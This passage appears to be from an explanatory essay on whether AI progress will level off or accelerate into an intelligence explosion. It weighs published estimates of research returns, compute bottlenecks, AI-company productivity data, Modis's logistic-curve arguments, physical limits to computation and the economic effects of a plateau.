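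*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also gives estimates for other areas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the published figures and adds one based mainly on how much computing power AI systems need to run. The chess estimate in the table comes from a 2024 paper by Erdil, Besiroglu and Anson Ho.

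| Estimate by | Based on | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of AI | | 1–4 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running AI | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

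Most of the central estimates are slightly above 1, but only two of the ranges exclude values below it. The central values also depend on judgment. Davidson and Houlden began with Epoch's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it five times:

1. They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable systems.
2. They raised it to 4 for improvements made after the initial training.
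3. They lowered it to 3, because in their scenario computing power for experiments stops growing.
4. They lowered it to 1.7, because researchers would no longer have ever larger computers on which to find easy improvements.
5. They lowered it to 1.2, because returns probably get worse as software approaches its limits.

The doubling in the first step is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. If the other steps stay the same, using 1.7 gives a final central estimate for r of about 1.0, which is at the threshold, and using 2.5 gives about 1.5, which is well above it.

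Tadepalli's result is equally sensitive to the choice of measurements. He combined four measurements of how quickly AI software becomes more efficient. Three imply a 2.5- to 3.2-fold improvement a year. The fourth implies only 9 percent, because it leaves out improvements whose benefit depends on larger training runs. Used alone, it would give an r of about 0.1.

Tadepalli also questions the assumption that quantity can replace quality. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough that they don't delay all the rest. He estimates from METR's time horizons and task lengths that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research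 work that still needs people.

This second condition holds by a wide margin in his central estimate, and efficiency is the more likely obstacle. When he varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of simulations. He warns that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the data are too weak to support such an estimate. His model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

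### Whether computing power limits the loop

AI researchers have to test their ideas with experiments that use a lot of computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips, each researcher can run fewer experiments.

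The effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily extra thinking can make up for missing experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if σ is below 1, total research input has an upper limit, however many AI researchers there are. Once research input reaches that limit, the equation becomes

dS/dt = constant·S^(1−β),

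and S grows in proportion to t^(1/β). If β is 0.5, for example, software improves as the square of time. Its percentage growth rate falls toward zero although the software has no ceiling at all. Only a negative β would still allow an explosion. That would mean that ideas get easier to find as software improves, in which case human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

This is a serious objection to the loop, but nobody knows σ. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power. According to Tadepalli, their results range from no substitution to easy substitution.

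A σ slightly below 1 could also allow a large acceleration. Davidson calculates in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that with a σ of about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The result is very sensitive to σ. If thinking and experiments have equal weight in the formula, progress would at most double in speed with a σ of 0.5.

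One argument against a low σ is that the amount of computing power per AI researcher has changed enormously without either computing power or researchers becoming a hard limit. But the experiments that matter most may be those nearly as large as the training of the newest systems. Davidson and Houlden note that growth in computing power hasn't increased the number of these experiments, because the newest systems have grown just as fast. If so, the history provides little evidence about σ. Eth and Davidson answer that better algorithms have also reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training, so an accelerating loop might keep reducing its own need for computing power.

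Fixed hardware could also create a ceiling in another way. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

C = min(A, T)·T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power available for training. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, and capability then stays at T² until someone adds more chips. Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests that real progress is partly like this. Of a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, they found that all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depended on scale.

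A bottleneck can exist within the software too. Suppose that training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduces the computing for that process to zero, overall efficiency only doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, because progress accelerates and then stalls. They expect the biggest early gains in work that is easy to check, such as making existing systems run faster. Some of these gains have low limits. For instance, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

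### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how close the loop is to sustaining itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff and computing power. Their condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

- the return to research, which is r in the notation used here and which they put at about 1;
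- the response of capabilities to better algorithms, which they put at 6.5 for capabilities measured by Epoch's index;
- the response of research effort to more capable AI.

The third quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each additional point on Epoch's index would have to make AI research at least about 15 percent more productive.

To compare this with experience, they used a survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. Anthropic's score rose by 16 points between the release of Claude Code in February 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain. They concluded that feedback isn't yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though it seems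 to be getting stronger.

An average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the first eight points had brought no benefit, the last eight would have brought 19 percent each, which is above the threshold. But the fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and a METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. In a note on the paper, its two contributors from METR (2026) called the calibration very loose and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

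AI companies have published other figures that seem to show a much stronger loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how its engineers went from writing code by hand to copying snippets from chatbots and then to using agents that write whole files. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80 percent of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5 percent before the preview release of Claude Code, and code output per person has risen eightfold. A chart that the programmer Willison (2026) reproduced from an OpenAI report shows the median researcher's spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August.

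Anthropic also divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by the staff time each takes, and rated how far AI had automated each one. It reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Tadepalli notes that it published only totals, so outsiders cannot check the individual ratings.

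Yet in the same month Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. Both findings can be true, because lines of code and spending measure activity, not progress. In Davidson and Houlden's model, with their middle values, a fourfold increase in research labor makes software progress only 1.5 to 2 times as fast, depending on whether the increase works like more researchers or like faster ones. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to growth in computing power, so overall progress would be only 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast.

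METR later estimated that Anthropic's internal index has been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which is higher than this, though the low end of its range is 1.5. Even if the index's rate of increase had truly doubled, that would not prove that the loop sustains itself, because Anthropic's staff and computing power have been growing too.

### What is left of the objection

The premise that every growth process has limits doesn't rule out an explosion. The example with an r of 2 has a ceiling and an inflection point, and it still produces a millionfold improvement in about five years.

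The objection still applies to the period before the loop closes, when AI is not yet good enough to take over research. So far, AI has improved with the help of rapidly growing computing power, data and investment. If those trends flatten before AI reaches that point, the explosion may never begin. Cunningham and colleagues mention that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026. Evidence about S-curves in chips, energy and investment is therefore relevant to whether the loop will start.

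Once AI does the research, the objector needs evidence that r is below 1 or that some other input limits the feedback loop. Both are plausible on current estimates. If experiments were the limiting input, progress would slow as the objector predicts, but it would not follow an S-curve because it would not approach a ceiling.

Even an r well below 1 would not guarantee a gradual transition, because replacing human researchers with a much larger number of AI researchers could cause a sudden jump in speed. Davidson and Houlden's middle estimate is that full automation would at first make software progress eight times as fast. If r stayed at only 0.5, each doubling of software efficiency in their model would take 23 percent longer than the last, and progress would slow to its old pace after ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement. Those ten doublings would take less than a year, compared with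 two and a half years at the recent rate of one every three months. To rule out such a jump, an objector would have to show that AI cannot take over research, that a shortage of computing power would make the initial speed-up small, or that software is already close to its maximum efficiency.

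## How high the ceiling is and whether saturation matters

If growth in machine capability levels off, as the objector expects, the consequences depend on how far the ceiling is above the present level and how quickly growth reaches it. Modis argues that the distance is short.

### The argument from the knee

In 2006, Modis estimated that less than 100-fold growth was still to come, and in 2012 he put it at 14-fold at most. Both estimates assume that the present is near the knee of the curve and that knees occur at a typical percentage of the ceiling. For his three past cases, he put the knee at 3 to 28 percent of the ceiling in 2006 and at 7 to 13 percent in 2012. He narrowed the range to 10 to 13 percent in *There Will Be No Singularity*, and could think of no growth process that would be worrying with only a 7- to 10-fold increase left.

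Modis thinks nobody could still confuse a logistic curve with an exponential once it reaches 13 percent of its ceiling. A trend that still looks exponential must therefore have at least sevenfold growth left, as Modis wrote in 2012, but this sets no upper limit on the growth.

The maximum comes from a different claim, that a process below 10 percent of its ceiling cannot have a serious impact on society. Modis compares such a process to a tree seedling, which rabbits can eat until it reaches about a tenth of its full height. His own fit to world population since the time of Christ contradicts the claim, because people had already changed most of the planet's land surface when the population was at 0.3 percent of that curve's ceiling.

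The impact of a technology depends on its absolute level, not on its share of an eventual maximum. Modis notes that a cell in a seedling's root might find a few centimeters unimaginably large, but he calls this point of view inappropriate. Yet people are in much the same position as the cell, because the effect machines have on them depends on how capable the machines are compared with people.

The knee doesn't appear at a consistent percentage of the ceiling in past cases, because its position depends on the scale of the graph. In 2006, Modis put the knee of American oil production at 10 percent of the ceiling. In 2012 he put it at 7 percent, choosing the early 1930s because cars had replaced almost all horses by then.

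For transistors per chip, he had to assume the ceiling. In 2006 Moore expected five more generations, each at most doubling the count, which put the 2006 level at 1/32 of the ceiling, or 3 percent. With three more generations expected in 2012, the figure became 1/8, or 12.5 percent. These percentages restate forecasts of the ceiling, so they can't be evidence for where ceilings lie.

### A limit for supercomputers

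Modis used the knee to set a limit on supercomputers. Kurzweil's chart reaches 6 × 10²³ operations per second in 2045. Modis doubted the trend would last that long, but for the sake of argument he treated 2045 as the knee and allowed further growth of less than a hundredfold. He concluded that no supercomputer would ever reach 10²⁵ operations per second, far below the 10⁵⁰ and more that Kurzweil forecast. A hundredfold increase, however, would give 6 × 10²⁵.

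In the same article, he put the knee of the curve for milestones at the present. If he had done the same for supercomputers, they would soon have exceeded his limit. The fastest machine at the time, IBM's BlueGene/L, performed 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and by 2013 China's Tianhe-2 was more than a hundred times as fast.

The table compares the limit of 10²⁵ with the largest systems of November 2026. The figure for LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer, comes from Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for data centers, measured in units of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip that performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

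| System | Operations per second | Growth left to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| LineShine, the fastest ranked supercomputer | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 million-fold |
| The two largest AI data centers together | 2.1 × 10²¹ | 4,700-fold |
| All 96 AI data centers that Epoch tracks | 1.6 × 10²² | 630-fold |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the supercomputer ranking is based on 64-bit arithmetic and the H100 figure on 16-bit. Even so, the limit Modis proposed in arguing against Kurzweil leaves room for a great deal of growth.

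In 2012, Modis gave another reason for a limit. He thought people would stop wanting more computing power, just as they no longer ask for faster cars or thinner pocket calculators. Growth in the ranking of the top 500 supercomputers has since slowed, but this was because AI data centers were buying the hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), the machines' combined speed rose by only 4.4 percent in six months, and the list had the fewest new entries since it began in 1993. Epoch reported in February 2026 that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year. Anyone who fitted a logistic curve to the ranking would have mistaken a change of buyers for saturation, though demand may still level off one day.

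### Limits from physics

Physicists can calculate some limits without fitting a curve. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Lloyd starts from the quantum-mechanical result that a system with average energy E can perform at most 2E/(πħ) elementary operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules by E = mc², so a one-kilogram computer can perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

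This is an upper bound, and Lloyd warns that computers may never reach it. An ordinary laptop falls far short because nearly all its energy is in the mass of its particles, and because it uses billions of electrons to store one bit. Kurzweil's 10⁵⁰ is therefore physically conceivable, but the bound is no reason to expect it.

Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT·ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit applies only to operations that lose information. As Lloyd explains, Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that computers can carry out any computation with reversible operations. In principle these need not release this heat, but nobody has yet built a competitive computer that uses them.

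The limit for conventional chips is much closer. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated it from the two main uses of energy on a chip, switching transistors and charging the wires between them. They drew random values from a plausible range for each quantity involved, such as the energy per switch, the length of the wires and the voltage. The middle result was about 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, so a factor of 40 or 1,000 would not be surprising.

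They also cite a finding that the energy efficiency of graphics processors had doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold gain over the H100, which came out in 2022, would take until about 2043. A 40-fold gain would take until about 2036, and a 1,000-fold gain until 2049.

The same limit applies to Kurzweil's preferred measure, computing power per dollar. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and the cost of the electricity to run it for five years at $3,000. If the chip were free, computing would be 11 times cheaper. If efficiency then rose 207-fold, the total gain would be about 2,300-fold. With Kurzweil's doubling time of 16 months, computing per dollar would reach that limit around 2038, seven years before his date for the Singularity. With Epoch's doubling time of 2.1 years for processors common in machine learning, it would reach the limit around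 2047.

This is a better argument against extending Kurzweil's line than any of the logistic fits, because it identifies what would stop the growth. It assumes that electricity doesn't get cheaper and that chips keep their present basic design. Ho and colleagues exclude alternatives such as reversible, optical and analog computing.

### The brain and the limits of software

The capability of an AI system depends on its software as well as its chips, and the human brain shows that efficient software is possible. In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, compared several ways of estimating how much computing power would match the brain. He thought 10¹⁵ operations per second was more likely than not to be enough with the right software, and he put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10 percent.

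By his central figure, one H100 has about the computing power of a brain. A machine at Modis's limit of 10²⁵ would then match ten billion brains, more than the number of people alive. If a brain needs 10²¹, the same machine would match only 10,000.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, use the brain to estimate how much software could improve. They suppose that the first AI as capable as top human experts takes 10²⁹ operations to train, whereas a person learns with about 10²⁴. Matching the brain would make training 100,000 times as efficient. They then allow a ten-million-fold improvement beyond the brain, for a total improvement of 10¹² times.

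Both parts of the estimate are uncertain. The figure of 10²⁴ is about the number of operations a brain would perform in 30 years at 10¹⁵ per second. If the brain performs 10¹⁷ per second, matching its efficiency would bring only a thousandfold gain. For gains beyond the brain's efficiency, Davidson and Houlden relied on interviewees' guesses about how large various improvements could be. They call these limits especially speculative, and one of the two researchers agreed in a later discussion that the true uncertainty is much wider than in their simulations.

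The table gives the estimates of how much room is left for growth. The second row is part of the third.

| What grows | Room for growth | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 10¹²-fold | Mostly informed guesses |
| Energy efficiency of conventional chips | 207-fold | One standard deviation either way gives 40- to 1,000-fold |
| Chip technology down to Landauer's limit | 10⁶-fold | Reversible computing might go further |
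| Number of chips, with energy captured on Earth | 10⁵-fold | Very rough; another 10⁹-fold with all the Sun's energy |

These factors look less extreme when converted into capability. Davidson and colleagues estimate that going from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about a thousandfold increase in effective computing power, which counts both hardware and software efficiency. If the relationship continues to hold, a trillionfold improvement in software would bring four more jumps of that size.

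So a remaining growth factor means little unless we know what is growing. Modis's factor of 14 would be less than half of one such jump in effective computing power. The same growth in METR's time horizon would take AI systems from 16-hour tasks to tasks of more than five working weeks.

None of these estimates shows that technology will get close to its physical limits. Aircraft, for example, stopped getting faster long before physics required it. But an objector who expects AI to level off soon has to point to an obstacle other than physical limits, such as cost, a shortage of data or lack of demand.

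### How long the climb takes

On a logistic curve, the height of the ceiling doesn't affect how long the main climb takes. Let a be the early growth rate, x the current level and M the ceiling. The logarithm ln(x/(M − x)) rises by a each year. It equals −ln 9 when x is 10 percent of the ceiling and ln 9 when x is 90 percent, so the time between those points is

2·ln 9/a = ln 81/a.

The early doubling time is ln 2/a, so the climb takes 6.3 early doubling times, whatever the value of M. The table applies this to four trends from earlier sections, on the assumption that each is the early part of a logistic curve.

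| Trend | Early doubling time | From 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon, since 2023 | about 4 months | 2.1 years |
| Computing per dollar, by Kurzweil's estimate | 16 months | 8.5 years |
| Computing per dollar, by Epoch's estimate | 2.5 years | 16 years |
| World market share of a new energy source | 15 years | 96 years |

With a doubling time of four months, nearly half of the total growth occurs in the twelve months around the inflection point. A year after the inflection point, the level is 89 percent of the ceiling. Most of the change would therefore have happened by the time people saw clear signs of a slowdown.

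A ceiling 100 times as high would delay this climb by a little over two years but would not make it longer. The climb's length depends on the shape of the curve. On the asymmetric curve that best fitted Wagenvoort's 120 technologies, the climb takes 8.5 early doubling times, or 2.8 years if the early doubling time is four months. Growth could also be much slower if it moved to a lower exponential rate first.

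Davidson and colleagues point out that when feedback makes growth accelerate, a higher ceiling allows a higher top speed, because progress has more time to speed up before it reaches the limit. They consider it conceivable that effective computing power could eventually double every day, about 100 times as fast as in recent years, though they say it is hard to give a good estimate.

They think a transition within minutes, hours or days is very unlikely. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed such a "fast takeoff" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Training a new leading system now takes about three months and the supply of chips is limited, so even with very aggressive assumptions, they expect a takeoff to last months.

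### Whether a plateau could still transform society

Astral Codex Ten argues that people can know a curve will flatten without knowing whether it will flatten below the level that worries them. The case for expecting AI to plateau at a transformative level is that human ability is probably not close to the maximum. Bostrom observed that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while computer chips run at billions of cycles a second. The skull limits the size of a brain, and nobody can copy a trained brain as they can copy software. Computers would keep these advantages even if AI stopped improving.

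Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg made a related argument in *Implications of a Software-Limited Singularity* (2010). If powerful hardware is already plentiful when the software for human-level AI arrives, developers can run many copies almost immediately, without further growth in hardware.

Davidson and colleagues assume that an AI is trained with 10²⁹ operations in three months, which requires about 1.3 × 10²² operations per second, slightly less than the combined capacity of the 96 data centers that Epoch tracks. If each copy of the AI needs 10¹⁵ operations per second, the same chips could then run 13 million copies. The world had about nine million full-time researchers in 2018, according to UNESCO, so the copies could more than double the number of researchers without further progress in AI. If each copy needs 10²¹ operations per second, the chips could run only 13. So the argument depends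 far more on how much computation each AI needs to run than on where improvement stops.

One reason for doubt is that physical work takes time. Davidson and colleagues consider it fairly plausible that rapid software improvement could stall after a thousandfold gain, about the size of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Further progress would then have to wait for better chips, which take many months to produce in quantity, and for new chip factories, which take years to build. Such delays could make the expansion take decades instead of months. They limit its speed but not its eventual size, and better AI might shorten them.

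Adoption can also be slow. The economic historian Paul David pointed out in 1990 that electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. A logistic curve through those figures takes about 30 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. Adoption took this long partly because factories had to change their layout to benefit from the motors. Hospitals, courts and construction companies might take as long to reorganize around AI. AI research faces much less of a delay, because the companies that develop the systems can use them at once. Slow adoption could therefore delay the effects on the wider economy while AI itself improved quickly.

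Modis doubts that greater intelligence would achieve much by itself, because the most intelligent people are generally not the richest, most powerful or happiest. But he is comparing people with one another, and their abilities differ far less than those of people and monkeys. He is also comparing individuals, whereas technology comes from the work of many people, and AI could add to their number.

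His doubt is more convincing for particular tasks. A clinical trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however intelligent its designers are. Weather forecasters cannot make up for missing measurements by reasoning better, because small errors in the starting data grow until the forecast is useless.

A simple model shows how much such tasks could hold back the economy. Suppose production needs all tasks in fixed proportions, AI does some of them at no cost, and all workers move to the rest. If s is the share of work that AI can't do, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/s. If AI can't do half of the work, output only doubles, as it would in 35 years of ordinary growth at 2 percent a year. If it can't do a tenth, output rises tenfold. The Maddison Project, which compiles historical economic data, estimates that world output per person has risen about 14-fold since 1820.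 If AI reached a plateau that left people a tenth of the work, output per person could therefore grow almost as much as it has over the past two centuries.
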